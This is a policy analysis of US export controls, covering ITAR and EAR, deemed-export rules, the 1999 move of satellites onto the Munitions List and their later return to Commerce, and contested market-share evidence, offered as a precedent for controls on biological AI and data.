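# Satellite export controls and deemed-export rules as precedents for controls on biological AI and data

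## How US export controls reach goods, information and people

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission to send certain goods, software or information to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The United States has two main sets of controls, one for military items and one for items with both civilian and military uses. Most of the evidence about the burdens these controls impose and the security they provide comes from two long disputes. The first began in 1999, when the United States moved commercial satellites onto its list of military items. The second concerns "deemed exports". Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as an export to that person's country, and universities have fought over this rule since the early 2000s. Both disputes now serve as precedents in debates about controls on biological AI and data.

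Suppose a graduate student from abroad is building a radiation sensor at a US university, and a satellite maker has offered to carry it into orbit. To design the bracket, the student needs the company's drawing of the satellite panel, which shows the hole pattern and the loads the panel can bear. If that satellite is on the list of military items, emailing the drawing to the student is an arms export, even when the student and the engineer who sends it live in the same city. Sending it without permission can be a crime.

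### Two regimes, two lists

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items and related information. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls runs them under the Arms Export Control Act. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, and some less sensitive military items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act. Items can move from one set of regulations to the other. In July 2026, the two departments published matching rules that moved most firearm silencers from ITAR to the EAR (Global Sanctions, *US shifts most firearm suppressors from ITAR to EAR control*, 2026).

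Each regime has a list of controlled items. ITAR uses the Munitions List, whose Category XV covers spacecraft. The EAR uses the Commerce Control List. *Export Controls and Universities* (Hardy, 2004), a paper from an association of research universities, describes that list as ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, running from nuclear materials to propulsion and space vehicles, with microorganisms and toxins alongside chemicals in category 1. Satellites can fall under either regime. Congress put all of them, including scientific ones, on the Munitions List in its defence authorisation act for 1999, but many have since moved back to the EAR, so its current text also has clauses for spacecraft.

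*General Policies and Processes*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), sets out two ways an item can be on the Munitions List. Either a category names it, or it falls into a catch-all for parts "specially designed" for something the list names. The catch-all excludes fasteners, such as the bolts that hold the student's sensor to the satellite, but that exclusion doesn't cover the drawing that shows where the bolts go. A listed part also stays under ITAR after someone builds it into an unlisted product, unless the rules provide otherwise, so a single US component can bring a foreign satellite under American control.

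The State Department changes the list by publishing rules in the Federal Register. One test is whether an item still gives a critical military or intelligence advantage. Crowell & Moring's *Department of State Issues Final Rule Effective Sept 15 2025 Updating ITAR* (2025) summarises an August 2025 rule that dropped lead-free birdshot and some equipment that protects satellite navigation from jamming, and added large uncrewed submarines with certain military features. A company unsure where its product belongs can ask the State Department for a "commodity jurisdiction" ruling. The department consults Defense and Commerce, considers the product's form, fit, function and performance, and must give a preliminary response within ten working days. The final answer has no fixed deadline, but the applicant may ask for faster handling after 45 days.

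Once an item is on the Munitions List, its maker must register with the State Department even if it never exports anything, and must get approval before each export unless an exemption applies. The approval is usually either a licence or a technical assistance agreement. A licence permits the export of a specific article or specific data. A technical assistance agreement is a contract, approved by the State Department, under which a US person may give foreign persons technical help or disclose technical data to them over the life of a project. A licence might be enough for the student's one drawing. If the engineer will also advise on the bracket design and go through the vibration tests, that is a "defense service", and the company will probably need an agreement. The student cannot apply for either, because only a US person can hold an ITAR approval, with narrow exceptions.

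The EAR are less restrictive than ITAR. Under the EAR, whether an export needs a licence depends on the item's entry in the Commerce list and on the country, and many combinations have exceptions. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that ITAR require authorisation for virtually any export of technical data to a foreign person. If the satellite had been under the EAR, the same email to the same student might have needed no paperwork.

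### When a conversation is an export

A country that has the drawings, the test results and someone to explain them can build a satellite without buying one. Controls on hardware alone would not cover that know-how, which a visitor can carry home. In a 2006 notice reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2006), BIS said its deemed-export rule was meant to stop foreign nationals of countries of concern from obtaining controlled US technology. The idea predates the satellite dispute, since the 1992 edition of ITAR (archived by EPIC as *International Traffic in Arms Regulations*) already counted disclosing technical data to a foreign person inside the United States as an export.

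Working out whether something is a deemed export takes three steps: what someone releases, who receives it, and which country that person stands for.

The release has to involve controlled information. Under ITAR this is "technical data", which eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* defines as information required to design, make, assemble, operate, repair, test or modify a listed article. Its examples include blueprints and drawings. The definition excludes general system descriptions and the general scientific and engineering principles taught in universities. The satellite maker's brochure is therefore not technical data, but the drawing with the hole pattern very likely is. The equivalent term in the EAR is "technology", and the EAR's deemed-export rule also covers source code, the human-readable form of a program, but not object code, the form a machine runs.

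Under ITAR's definitions, as held by the legal database Lexaris in September 2026, technical data can be released through conversation, writing, or an inspection that reveals it. Letting a foreign student look at a satellite through a window is not a release if the student learns nothing technical from it. Giving the student the password to a folder of technical drawings requires the same authorisation as giving them the drawings. The EAR defines release similarly.

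According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the deemed-export rule covers releases to every foreign national in the United States, from tourists to visiting scholars, except permanent residents (green card holders) and protected persons such as refugees and asylum holders. ITAR makes nearly the same distinction. A student on a visa counts as foreign under both regimes, however long the student has lived in the United States.

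The EAR and ITAR treat nationality differently. Under the current EAR text, Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, a release is an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under section 120.50(b) of the current ITAR, it is an export to every country in which the person "has held or holds citizenship or holds permanent residency". The State Department proposed in February 2022 to stop counting past citizenships, but the September 2026 ITAR text still has the old wording. The law firm WSGR welcomed the proposal and worked through the case of a Haitian who becomes Canadian. The table applies both rules and the 2022 proposal to a few people.

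| Person | EAR | ITAR today | ITAR under the 2022 proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haitian who became Canadian and kept both citizenships | Canada | Canada and Haiti | Canada and Haiti |
| Haitian who became Canadian and renounced Haitian citizenship | Canada | Canada and Haiti | Canada |
| Indian citizen who later gained permanent residence in Canada | Canada | India and Canada | India and Canada |
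| Any foreign citizen with a US green card | Not a foreign person | Not a foreign person | Not a foreign person |

Older guides can be misleading on this point. The export controls chapter in the National Academies' *Optimizing the Nation's Investment in Academic Research* (2016) describes ITAR as depending on country of birth, which the current definition does not mention. Commerce proposed a country-of-birth test for the EAR in the mid-2000s but dropped it in 2006 after receiving hundreds of comments.

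The difference matters in practice because ITAR has a list of proscribed countries, and nearly all the exemptions for technical data exclude nationals of those countries. A student who gave up such a citizenship years ago still counts as a national of that country under ITAR. Universities have one exemption of their own, in eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*. They may disclose unclassified technical data to a foreign person who is their full-time regular employee, lives in the United States throughout the job, is not a national of a proscribed country, and has been told in writing not to pass the data on. Hardy pointed out that this typically excludes students and may exclude postdoctoral researchers, depending on who pays them. The exemption also covers only disclosures by the university, so it would not help the satellite maker send its drawing.

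### Two ways out, and where they stop

Most of what happens in a university never meets these rules, because of two exclusions.

The simpler one is for published information, which ITAR calls "public domain". Anyone may share material with anyone if it is already in bookshops, public libraries, open subscriptions or patents, or has been presented at a conference open to the public. Small differences between the regimes could matter a good deal for digital material. ITAR's list of routes into the public domain includes conferences only if they are held in the United States, and it has no entry for websites. Hardy thought in 2004 that a free public website clearly counted as publication under the EAR and "likely" did under ITAR. ITAR also recognises unlimited release in any form, but only after the responsible government agency has approved it.

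The fundamental research exclusion reaches further, because it protects results before they are published. It goes back to National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD 189), which President Reagan issued in September 1985. The directive followed a 1982 National Academies study of how far controls should reach into scientific communication. It set a national policy that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control over federally funded university research, the government was to classify the work, and otherwise leave it alone. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, reaffirmed the directive in November 2001, and senior Pentagon officials did so again in 2008 and 2010.

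However, the directive rules out restrictions on unclassified federally funded research "except as provided in applicable U.S. statutes", which include the export-control acts. This exception leaves room for universities and regulators to disagree about which research is exempt. Universities tend to read NSDD 189 as allowing restrictions only on classified research, whereas the agencies apply the narrower exclusion written in the regulations.

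The EAR version of the exclusion, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, covers technology and software that arise from research in science, engineering or mathematics and that the researchers intend to publish, whether or not a journal ever accepts the paper. The current text does not limit the exclusion to universities, whereas ITAR limits its version to accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States. That limit is awkward for space science, where a university usually works with a company or a national laboratory. Finarelli and Alexander (2008), reporting on a National Research Council workshop about ITAR and space research, found confusion over whether ITAR required results to be already published or only intended for publication.

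The exclusion's most important limit is that it covers the results of research but not controlled inputs such as the student's drawing. Under a note to the EAR text, the exclusion does not apply to controlled technology that someone releases in order to conduct fundamental research. The maker's proprietary data therefore stay controlled even if the student plans to publish every measurement the sensor takes. The student can discuss those measurements freely with colleagues from any country, but might still not be allowed to see the panel the sensor sits on.

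Contracts can also end the exclusion. Under the EAR, a sponsor may review a paper before publication without ending it if the review is to protect patent rights and causes only a temporary delay, or is to make sure the paper does not reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied. But if the researchers accept a sponsor's right to block publication, the results are no longer "intended to be published" and come under the EAR until the restriction lapses. The same happens when a government contract gives the agency a veto over publication or bars non-citizens from the project, until the researchers have met those terms and are free to publish. ITAR has a similar rule for university research. The contract terms a university accepts can therefore change what it may lawfully tell a foreign student.

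Both exclusions cover only information, not hardware, so a university often needs a licence to send a controlled instrument to a partner abroad. The National Academies note that this applies even when the partner built the instrument and is only getting it back. For equipment that stays on campus, the manuals and specifications may be controlled technology even though the experiment is fundamental research. Universities long assumed that the fundamental research exclusion let foreign students learn to run such equipment, but government auditors challenged this in 2004.

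### What the controls can cost

Export controls impose at least four kinds of burden, though people arguing about the controls often treat them as one. The different kinds leave very different evidence.

Direct compliance cost is the money and staff time spent following the rules. A large research university may own 100,000 or more instruments, by the National Academies' estimate, and must itself determine which are on a control list. Most universities employ export-control officers or specialist lawyers for this, and also train their researchers. These costs appear in budgets, so a survey or audit can measure them, though someone still has to decide how much of an officer's salary to attribute to export controls.

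Delay is the time a project spends waiting. Bloomfield and colleagues estimate that a first authorisation from either agency takes a month or more. Delay is the easiest of the four to measure well, because agencies record when an application arrives and when they decide it. But these records leave out the weeks that the satellite maker's lawyers spend deciding whether to apply, and they don't show whether the delay mattered. If the launch date is fixed, a month's delay might mean that the student's sensor misses the flight.

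Companies can also lose partners and sales because of the controls. The satellite maker may decide that the sensor does not justify the trouble of involving a foreign student. A foreign customer may buy a satellite sold as "ITAR-free", meaning one with no US parts subject to ITAR. Sales and market shares are easy to count, so much of the public argument has relied on them. It is harder to show that the rule caused a lost sale, since the customer may have gone elsewhere over price or because its own government wanted a domestic supplier. To measure the loss, an analyst needs to estimate what would have happened without the rule.

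The hardest burden to see is research that never begins. The National Academies' chapter reports that researchers, and sometimes their university administrations, have given up projects rather than face licensing, and it ranks this chilling effect above the administrative load. It says such cases are "difficult to document" and does not count them. A project that nobody proposed leaves no licence application or budget line. Researchers can describe such projects when asked, but their memories may be selective, and people with a grievance are more likely to answer. A comparison between fields or groups that a rule affected and similar ones it did not would be stronger evidence, where one exists.

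Part of each burden comes from overcompliance, which means restricting more than a rule requires out of fear or uncertainty. Finarelli and Alexander write that because the boundaries of ITAR are unclear and some violations are crimes, institutions read the rules conservatively and take on burdens they might not need to bear. If a university keeps all foreign students out of a laboratory because one instrument in it might be controlled, a clearer rule could remove much of that burden with no loss of security. The burden of a refused licence for a sensitive component, however, is intended. Studies that add the two kinds of burden together provide little evidence about whether the control is worth having. That judgement also depends on what foreign militaries would have gained without the control.

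Biological AI and data now raise the same questions. Biological AI models learn from biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes and other living systems. Much of that data is sequence data, which records the order of letters in DNA or RNA or of amino acids in a protein. Like the satellite drawing, a sequence file or a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) can cross a border in an email. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the EAR already control proprietary information on how to produce pathogens such as Nipah virus, so a US company that shares such information with a Canadian colleague while testing an AI model for dangerous biological knowledge may be exporting it to Canada. How far new controls should go is unsettled. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened the rules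 on advanced chips and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. The government had never enforced that rule, a Biden-era attempt to control exports of chips and some model weights.

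## How commercial satellites moved onto and off the Munitions List

The United States has treated commercial satellites as munitions for most of the time that companies have sold them. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner 2020) dates the practice to 1976. The 1999 law that companies and universities came to resent restored this treatment after a short break. The length of that break matters because many estimates of the law's cost compare the years after it with the years just before.

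### A short spell under Commerce

Satellites became a serious export-control problem when American makers began launching them on Chinese rockets. The January 1986 Challenger disaster grounded the space shuttle, which US policy had required companies to use, and a European Ariane rocket exploded within months. According to *Satellites, Security, and Scandal* (Lamb 2005), the Reagan administration agreed in September 1988 to let US companies use China's Long March rockets, partly in return for Chinese assurances about missile sales in the Middle East. After the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, Congress barred satellite exports to China unless the president waived the ban in the national interest. In *China*, a Congressional Research Service report, Kan (2002) counts 13 such waivers by Presidents Bush and Clinton, covering 20 satellite projects.

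Satellite makers wanted the Commerce Department to license their exports because it weighed commercial interests and worked to clearer deadlines. In October 1992, the Bush administration moved communications satellites to the Commerce list unless they had one of nine militarily sensitive features, such as resistance to jamming, encryption or links between satellites. According to Lamb, about half moved. Little changed in practice, however. Lihani (1999), in *Shifts in U.S. Export Controls Force Changes Upon Commercial Satellite Manufacturers*, reports that Commerce licensed only three commercial satellite exports between 1993 and 1996.

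President Clinton decided in March 1996 to move the remaining commercial communications satellites off the Munitions List, and the State and Commerce Departments published the rules that October and November. According to Lihani, the State Department still licensed rockets, detailed satellite design data, and any technical help to a launch company, including help in analysing a failed launch.

| Period | Who licensed commercial communications satellites |
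| --- | --- |
| Before October 1992 | State |
| October 1992 to autumn 1996 | State if the satellite had a sensitive feature, otherwise Commerce |
| Autumn 1996 to 14 March 1999 | Commerce |
| 15 March 1999 to November 2014 | State |
| Since November 2014 | Mostly Commerce |

All commercial communications satellites were outside ITAR for only about 28 months before the 1999 law took effect. Hoffner, counting by calendar year, gives the figure as three years. Even counting from the partial move of 1992, the period was less than six and a half years.

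### What the engineers passed on

On 15 February 1996 a Long March 3B rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite built by the American company Space Systems/Loral, veered off course at launch and crashed into a village near Xichang. The State Department had licensed the satellite, and the crash came months before the transfer to Commerce, not after it as Hoffner states.

The crash was the third Long March failure in just over three years to destroy an American-made satellite, and insurers refused to cover further launches without an independent review. China's state launch company asked Wah Lim, a senior Loral engineer, to chair one. He recruited engineers from Loral, its rival Hughes and several European firms, and they met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing that spring. The Chinese had traced the crash to a bad connection in one part of the rocket's guidance unit.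 The reviewers thought the fault might lie elsewhere and recommended tests. In May, Loral employees faxed the preliminary report to China without a licence. A Pentagon export official learned of this from a trade newspaper and telephoned the company. Chinese tests over the summer placed the fault in a different section of the guidance unit, one the reviewers had raised as a possible cause.

Loral gave a different account, according to Kan. The company said the reviewers had agreed with the Chinese diagnosis, supplied no test data and passed on no significant technology. It did admit that the report had gone to China before anyone consulted the State Department.

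The Hughes case began in January 1995, when an explosion destroyed the Apstar-2 satellite. Hughes blamed the rocket's fairing, the nose cone that shields the satellite during launch, and wanted to persuade the Chinese to fix it. A Commerce licensing officer approved the release of Hughes's findings because he mistakenly believed the fairing was part of the satellite. It is part of the rocket, so the decision belonged to the State Department. Lamb reports that China based later fairings partly on Hughes's advice. The Pentagon also concluded that Hughes had shown Chinese engineers how to improve their coupled loads analysis, a calculation of the forces on the rocket and satellite in flight.

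In a third case, the State Department charged Lockheed Martin over its 1994 assessment of a Chinese kick motor, which pushes a satellite into its final orbit after launch.

The central accusation in all three cases concerned rockets and their motors. Marion Blakey, head of the aerospace industry's main lobby group, later argued in Breaking Defense that Congress had punished satellite exports for a leak of rocket data. The record largely supports her argument, though she had an interest in making it.

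All the companies settled, so no court ruled on whether their help had broken the law. Lockheed Martin agreed to penalties of $13 million in June 2000. In January 2002 Loral agreed to pay $14 million and spend at least $6 million on compliance, without admitting or denying the charges. Loral also said that the Justice Department had dropped its criminal investigation. Boeing had bought Hughes's satellite business in 2000. SpaceNews reported that Boeing's satellite arm and Hughes settled 123 charges for $32 million in March 2003. According to Boeing (2003), $20 million of that was cash and the rest was past and future spending on compliance.

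In the Hughes case, the State Department took the position that technical help could be a "defense service" even when every fact involved was already public. On this view, the exclusion for published information covers a document but not an expert who helps a foreign engineer use it.

### The security case

The argument that this help endangered the United States rests on how closely Chinese rockets and missiles are related. Kan notes that the CSS-4, an intercontinental missile, also served as the booster for three series of Long March rockets, and that the same state companies worked on both. In a CIA comparison of 11 kinds of technology, six were the same in rockets and missiles, four were similar, and only the warhead was unique to missiles. Advice on how to find a fault in a guidance unit may be more useful than the repair itself, because engineers can apply the method to the next rocket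 or to a missile.

Government reviewers disagreed about how much harm had followed. The CIA saw no proliferation concern in the Loral report. The Pentagon's technology security office reportedly concluded in May 1997 that Loral and Hughes had significantly improved the guidance of China's nuclear missiles and harmed national security. In 1998, an interagency team tried to reconcile these views. It thought the review might have helped China find the fault sooner, and worried most about China's exposure to Western diagnostic methods. Lamb writes that none of the investigations found actual harm, which seems to contradict the Pentagon office's 1997 conclusion.

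The link to missiles is weaker in the Hughes case. The House Select Committee, in *Satellite Launches in the PRC*, acknowledged that China's deployed missiles did not use fairings, though it thought a submarine-launched missile might use one. A Pentagon assessment in December 1998 found that Hughes's help had probably not altered the strategic balance, but did not examine whether China had used it for missiles. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, said in October 1998 that any transfers had improved Chinese missiles "only incrementally". The public evidence supports a real gain in the reliability of China's rockets. It does not demonstrate a gain for its missiles, though one is plausible.

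There was also a case for controlling the satellites themselves. Features such as jamming resistance have military uses, and Kan quotes President Jiang Zemin as saying in 1991 that China should build one telecommunications system for both civil and military needs. By the late 1990s, more of the presidential waivers were for satellites that China would use as well as launch.

### Section 1513 and the March 1999 rules

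The affair became a political scandal in April 1998, when the *New York Times* reported that the Justice Department was investigating Loral and Hughes. Two months earlier President Clinton had approved another Loral satellite for launch in China, and Loral's chairman had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996. A Justice Department task force reportedly found no evidence that the chairman had corruptly influenced the decision. In June the House voted 409 to 10 to set up a select committee of five Republicans and four Democrats, chaired by Christopher Cox, a California Republican.

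The 1999 law predates the Cox committee's report, which is often described as its cause. Congress enacted the law on 17 October 1998, more than two months before the committee unanimously approved its classified report. The public version, released in May 1999, covered much more than satellites, including the theft of nuclear weapons secrets. On satellites, the committee found that dividing licensing between two departments had allowed technology to leak, that security at Chinese launch sites was poor, and that companies could not be relied on to police themselves.

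Section 1513 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522* moved "all satellites and related items" from the Commerce list to the Munitions List on 15 March 1999. This included scientific satellites because the wording made no distinction by purpose. The section also had no exception for allies, so a sale to Britain needed a munitions licence just as a sale to China did.

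Section 1516 defined "related items" to include satellite fuel, test equipment, interface hardware and replacement parts. Category XV of the Munitions List, as reprinted in ASRC Federal's *US Munitions List Category XV*, also covered every component "specifically designed or modified" for a listed spacecraft. Once all satellites were on the list, that clause applied to their parts too, probably even the student's mounting bracket. The State Department's March 1999 rules added the ground stations that track and control satellites. Lihani noted that the rules also extended "technical data" to basic facts a launch company needs, such as a satellite's mass and how it attaches to the rocket. Almost any conversation between an American customer and a foreign launch company now needed a technical assistance agreement.

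A different provision, Section 1514, dealt directly with what Loral and Hughes had done. It required a State Department licence for any American taking part in a crash investigation after a foreign launch, and Pentagon monitors at both the launch and the investigation. Launches by allies were exempt. Since the State Department already controlled help with launch failures, Congress could have passed Section 1514 and left satellites with Commerce. The best argument for moving them anyway is that a single licensing department would have made the Apstar-2 mistake, in which a Commerce official approved something he had no authority to approve, less likely. That argument concerns who should review exports to China, and gives little reason to treat a part sold to a German satellite maker as a munition.

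At a June 2000 hearing, printed as the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Oversight of Satellite Export Controls* (2001), Commerce's William Reinsch said a German satellite would come under US control if it contained a piece of American plastic film, but not if its maker bought the same film in Britain. He blamed the change for part of the fall in the American market share. John Holum of the State Department, which had not wanted responsibility for satellites back, warned against exaggerating such effects. He reported that applications needing review by several agencies took 50 working days on average, down from 70 in the first six months, but conceded that parts makers now needed licences for routine plant visits and bids. From July 2000 the State Department offered four-year bulk licences for many exports to allies, and in 2002 it gave universities a partial exemption.

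Holum also told the senators that the law was meeting its security objectives, citing as evidence that the department had thoroughly scrutinized more than 2,000 applications. This shows that the review process was working, but not that China learned less.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the 1999 rule slowed China's space or missile programmes. Two decades later, Hoffner still listed the question as one for future research. Long March rockets had at least 20 successful launches in a row between October 1996 and October 2000, a run that began after the failure reviews and continued after the law took effect. This is consistent with American advice having worked, but Chinese engineers may also have solved their problems alone, and the launch record doesn't show how they would have fared without the 1999 rule.

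### The return to Commerce

Section 1513 had also taken away the president's power to move satellites off the Munitions List. They were the only dual-use items that a statute required the government to treat as munitions, so changing their status took another act of Congress. In 2009 Congress asked for a study of the risks. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) concluded that keeping widely available satellites on the list brought "no noticeable benefit to national security". Foreign suppliers sold equivalents, so strict controls would not stop other countries' space programmes. When buyers avoided American parts, the US government also knew less about what those countries were building. The departments based their conclusion on judgement, not measurement, but they had the most reason to defend the controls.

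The departments said that a country with little space experience could use the satellites for basic military communications, imaging or jamming, and they supported the move only if Commerce kept adequate controls. They wanted military and intelligence satellites, high-performance imaging satellites and services for foreign launches to stay on the Munitions List. That last category covers much of what Loral and Hughes had done.

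The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2013, signed on 2 January 2013, restored the president's authority to take satellites off the Munitions List. *Space Export Controls Update* (Wolf, 2014), a Commerce Department presentation, lists the steps that followed. The departments published final rules on 13 May 2014. Radiation-hardened chips moved to the EAR in June, and most other items followed in November. The items went into a new group of entries called 9x515, where the "x" stands for a letter that distinguishes hardware from software and technology.

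The same act banned exports of the transferred satellites and related items to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. Hoffner quotes a senior Commerce official as saying that no American part, however minor, could reach China, even inside a foreign-made satellite. In Hoffner's view, this ban made the reform politically possible. Because controls on China did not loosen, the 2014 change does not show what would happen if they did.

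In October 2024 Commerce further eased exports to allies by removing licence requirements for some imaging and in-orbit servicing spacecraft going to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and relaxing them for certain less sensitive items going to more than 40 countries. State and Commerce also proposed moving more space items from the Munitions List to the EAR. As of 2026, satellites are still divided between the two.

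## Market statistics: did the 1999 transfer cost US satellite makers their share?

Critics of the 1999 transfer usually began with market share. American companies dominated satellite manufacturing in the 1990s but lost ground to European rivals within a few years of satellites' return to the Munitions List. At a congressional hearing, Representative Gerald Connolly asked why the US share of the world market had dropped from 65.1% in 1997 to 41.4% in 2007. Pierre Chao, who was presenting a think tank's study, answered that there were many factors, and that the study had found no smoking gun but had found "a whiff of gun powder". Burris (2010), in *Tilting at windmills?*, quotes the exchange and doubts that anyone can divide the blame accurately.

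US satellite makers' share fell on all the common measures, but by very different amounts. The fullest set is in the Air Force Research Laboratory and Department of Commerce's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), which covers the years before 1999, a three-year transition, and the years from 2002. *Common Ground*, a 2000 magazine column by Mowry, who ran the manufacturers' trade group, the Satellite Industry Association, counts orders instead. *Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (2008), written for the Pentagon by Van Atta, Bittmann and colleagues, uses their own database of sales and launches. Burris cites another count, limited to contracts open to foreign companies.

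| What the analysts counted | Before | Around the change | After | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue from making satellites of all kinds | 63% (1996–98) | 52% (1999–2001) | 42% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory and Department of Commerce |
| Commercial communications satellites launched, any orbit | 84% (1994–98) | 79% (1999–2001) | 65% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory and Department of Commerce |
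| Commercial communications satellites launched, geostationary only | 72% (1994–98) | 66% (1999–2001) | 62% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory and Department of Commerce |
| Orders for commercial geostationary satellites | 75% (1995–99) | 38% (January–July 2000) | – | Mowry |
| Commercial geostationary satellites, by main contractor | 68% (1995–99) | – | 58% (2000–06) | Van Atta and colleagues |
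| Contracts open to foreign competition | about 80% (before 1999) | – | about 60% (by 2006) | Burris |

A geostationary satellite circles the Earth once a day, so it stays above one point on the equator. Most large communications satellites are geostationary, and they make up most of the export market.

Counting launches gives every satellite equal weight, whatever it cost. In the late 1990s American companies built large constellations of small satellites in low orbits. Iridium alone launched 88 satellites between 1997 and 1999, according to Hoffner. These constellations pushed the American share up to 84%, and it was bound to drop once they were complete. Without them, the share fell by 10 percentage points rather than 19.

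Revenue figures give more weight to expensive satellites, but they include satellites that governments bought. The US government spends more on military space than all other governments combined, so a year with many military launches can raise the American share even if no foreign customer returns to US makers. Revenue and launch figures also lag behind buyers' decisions, because a satellite is counted only when it is launched.

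The Aerospace Industries Association, the lobby group that Marion Blakey headed, cited steeper declines, but its figures varied. Its *Satellite Export Control Rules must be updated* gave a fall from 73% to 27%. In testimony reported by SatNews (2009), Blakey said the American share of the export market had gone from about 70% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. By 2012 the association was citing a fall from 65% to "as low as 30 percent" (SatNews, 2012). The choice of 2005 as an end point matters a good deal, because Van Atta and colleagues put the American share of geostationary revenue at 37% in 2005 and 75% in 2006.

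### Orders in 2000

Order figures count a sale when the customer chooses a supplier, so they should respond quickly to a new rule. They are the industry's best statistical evidence. But customers probably placed fewer than 20 orders in seven months of 2000, so a single contract could change the US share by five percentage points or more.

A study of the full year 2000 gave a less extreme result. The Satellite Industry Association and the research company Futron conducted it in 2001 with funding from California's trade agency. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* reported its main finding, that the American share had fallen 30 points to 45% in 2000. If that figure also counts geostationary orders, American companies must have done better in the last five months of the year than in the first seven.

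The study compared orders for geostationary satellites in 1998, the last full year before the change, with those in 2000. Orders to California's manufacturers, who made up most of the American industry, fell from 16 to 13, while orders to European manufacturers rose from 6 to 16. California's share of the two groups' combined orders fell from 73% to 45%, although its manufacturers lost only three orders. Most of the fall came from growth in the market, all of which went to European companies.

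Chance is unlikely to explain a year like that. If US makers had a 75% chance of winning each of the 29 orders independently, they would win 13 or fewer about once in 2,000 years. Real orders are not independent, because one operator may buy several satellites from the same company. The share also swings widely when no rule has changed, and it jumped 38 points between 2005 and 2006. But the share did not return to 75% afterwards. It averaged 58% from 2000 to 2006, so something had probably changed by 2000.

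The study attributed the fall mainly to the export rules, and estimated that California had lost $1.2 billion in contracts and 1,000 jobs in that year alone. Three missing orders at up to $250 million each would total at most $750 million, so the estimate probably also includes new business that Californian companies might have won. The State Department attributed the fall to stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites as well as regulation. Neither side was neutral, since the department ran the licensing and the association wanted it to stop.

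A customer's public comments supported the association's case. Conny Kullman, head of the satellite operator Intelsat, said his company was prepared to pay slightly more for a foreign satellite because it had trouble getting basic information from American bidders. Those bidders now had to wait for State Department approval, so an operator comparing bids would hear from the Europeans first. But in its statement, the association conceded that nobody could attribute all the lost business to the controls.

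### What else changed around 2000

An analyst can use a series of market shares with one break in it to tell when the share fell and by how much, and to rule out causes that came too late. But the series alone is not enough to divide the fall between causes that began at the same time, because the figures would be the same whichever cause was responsible. That requires a comparison, such as a similar American industry that went through the same years without the new rule.

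Burris lists some of the other things that changed around 2000. American manufacturers sold satellite operators they owned, and so lost more or less captive customers. Governments privatised other operators, which then merged, ordered less and stopped spreading contracts among suppliers. More countries were learning to build satellites. The loss of captive customers, at least, cannot fully explain the decline, because the US share of contracts open to competition, which exclude sales within a company, still fell from about 80% to about 60%.

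Official documents were often less careful. The Congressional Research Service's 2012 report *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market* stated as fact that the law had encouraged foreign rivals to gain share at American expense. In *The Global Impact of ITAR on the For-Profit and Non-Profit Space Communities*, Lohmeyer, Dwyer and colleagues (2012) judged it impossible to tell whether ITAR or growing competition was responsible.

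### Hoffner's objections

Hoffner's 2020 article is the most thorough attack on the market-share argument. Hoffner points out that the American share of manufacturing revenue was already returning to its old level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, the highest on record, while ITAR still covered every satellite. Hoffner also notes that studies blaming ITAR nearly always stop at 2008.

Customers had ordered the 2013 satellites well before the return to Commerce in November 2014, so the delay between order and launch cannot explain this recovery. The recovery is strong evidence against predictions of permanent decline. *The effects of export control on the space industry*, a January 2006 essay in The Space Review, had warned that American leadership in satellites would be gone in less than a generation.

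The controls may still have reduced the US share before it recovered, and Hoffner concedes that the share might have been even higher without them. The revenue figures also include government satellites, and the commercial side seems to have recovered later or less. International Trade Administration (2011) put the American share of commercial communications satellites at about 50% over the previous five years. The rule had also become less of a burden. Burris reports that the State Department took an average of 43 days to process a licence application in 2006 and 16 days in 2008. Those averages cover all military exports, and satellite cases often took longer, but a customer in 2010 probably faced shorter delays than one in 2000.

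The revenue figures support Hoffner's objection about the lag, even on a shorter estimate than Hoffner's. The Space Review put the gap between contract and launch at 20 to 30 months, while Hoffner thinks it is often three years or more. The American share of revenue was about 64% in each year from 1997 to 1999, fell to 52% in 2000 and 40% in 2001, and then stayed between 38% and 47% until 2006. On the shorter estimate, the satellites launched in 2000 were ordered between mid-1997 and spring 1999, when the Commerce Department was still licensing them. About half the fall in revenue share had therefore happened before ITAR could have influenced many purchases.

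The revenue series is a poor guide to the 1999 rule's effect, because much of its early fall probably reflects the completion of the American constellations. The rule could also have affected early revenue, though. Congress passed the law in October 1998, so some buyers may have anticipated it. Satellites already on order also still needed a State Department licence before they could leave for a foreign launch site, and a late licence could push their revenue into another year.

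The Air Force and Commerce team corrected for the lag between order and launch in the later period but not in the earlier one. They treated 1999 to 2001 as a transition, because satellites launched then could have been licensed by either Commerce or State, and started the later period in 2002. But the satellites launched from 1994 to 1998 were ordered between roughly mid-1991 and early 1997, and for nearly all that time the State Department was licensing either all commercial communications satellites or about half of them.

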